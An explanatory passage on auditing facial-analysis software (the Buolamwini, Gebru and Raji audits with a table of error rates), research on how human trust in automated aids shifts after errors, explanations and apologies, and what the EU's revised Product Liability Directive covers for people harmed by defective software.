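Researchers can also hold vendors to account by publishing test results. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified people's gender from photographs. Errors were most common for darker-skinned women. For their 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software and tested software from two companies that the first audit had not named.

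| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released better software. The publicity may well have encouraged them, though some of the improvement might have come anyway. The first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, so we cannot compare their progress with that of the named companies. But their high error rates show that exposing a fault in some vendors' products had not led every other vendor to fix the same fault.

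The results also show why it is risky to assume that a vendor has fixed its software. A user who assumed this after hearing that the companies had responded to the criticism would have been largely right about Microsoft, but IBM's software still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. Raji and Buolamwini tested only the software, so their results do not show whether users checked its output more or less after the first audit.

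### Trust after an error or a claimed repair

People seem to treat one system's failure as a warning about others. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported 13 studies of how 3,724 people reacted to news of mistakes in government services. Participants generalised more readily from one algorithm's mistake to another algorithm than from one person's mistake to another person. This supports the idea that an official who hears about a fault elsewhere could begin to doubt her own software. However, the studies concerned public opinion and did not show that officials would check more files.

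Such doubts can also spread to reliable tools. In a 2010 experiment by David Keller and Stephen Rice, people steered a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges, each with its own automated aid. Participants treated a perfectly reliable aid the same way as unreliable ones. A caseworker who hears about the faulty payroll match might similarly start ignoring a sound address check from the same vendor.

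An explanation of the fault might help her distinguish between them, but it can also make people trust a system too much. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested this in 2003 by asking students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Those who also learned why it might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. Perhaps an error seems less worrying once people know its cause. A vendor's notice should therefore give the error rate and the retest results as well as the cause.

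A promise to do better can restore trust without proof that anything has been fixed. In a 2015 experiment by Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, a robot guided people badly through a virtual building and then offered to lead them out in an emergency. An apology or promise right after the mistake did little to restore trust, but the same message worked much better when given as people were deciding whether to follow the robot again. If officials react similarly, a label reading "improved matching" beside a flag could reassure them more than an earlier press release.

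These experiments make both responses to a ruling plausible. No published study appears to have measured how much a vendor's other users deferred to its software before and after a court or regulator sanctioned the vendor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested Dutch civil servants only after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the government, rather than a vendor, was held to account. The repeated wrongful arrests in the Jacksonville area did not follow a sanction against a vendor either.

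Agency logs could provide a better test. Researchers could compare how often officials opened the files behind flags before and after a ruling against a vendor, both in agencies that used that vendor's software and in agencies that used another company's. They would also need to add some flags known to be right and some known to be wrong to the caseload, to tell whether officials were checking carefully or just rejecting every flag.

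### What the EU's product-liability rules may reveal

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) could produce more public findings about software. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by defective software generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

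The directive protects individuals, not the agencies that buy software. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that the person did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, nor does it cover discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself.

A claimant who lost only his housing benefit therefore could not recover the money under these rules. He might have a claim if the lost payment led to a diagnosed illness, but he would have to show that defective software caused the illness. Someone held in jail after a false facial recognition match would face the same limits. Both might have other claims under national law, against the agency as well as the vendor.

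Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needs to remain safe. This gives officials slightly more reason to expect repairs, but the manufacturer is not normally responsible if the agency fails to install the update.

The directive could help other users learn about faults because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, although they must protect its trade secrets. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. An agency could search the database for its vendor's name, but it would not find cases the vendor settled before judgment.
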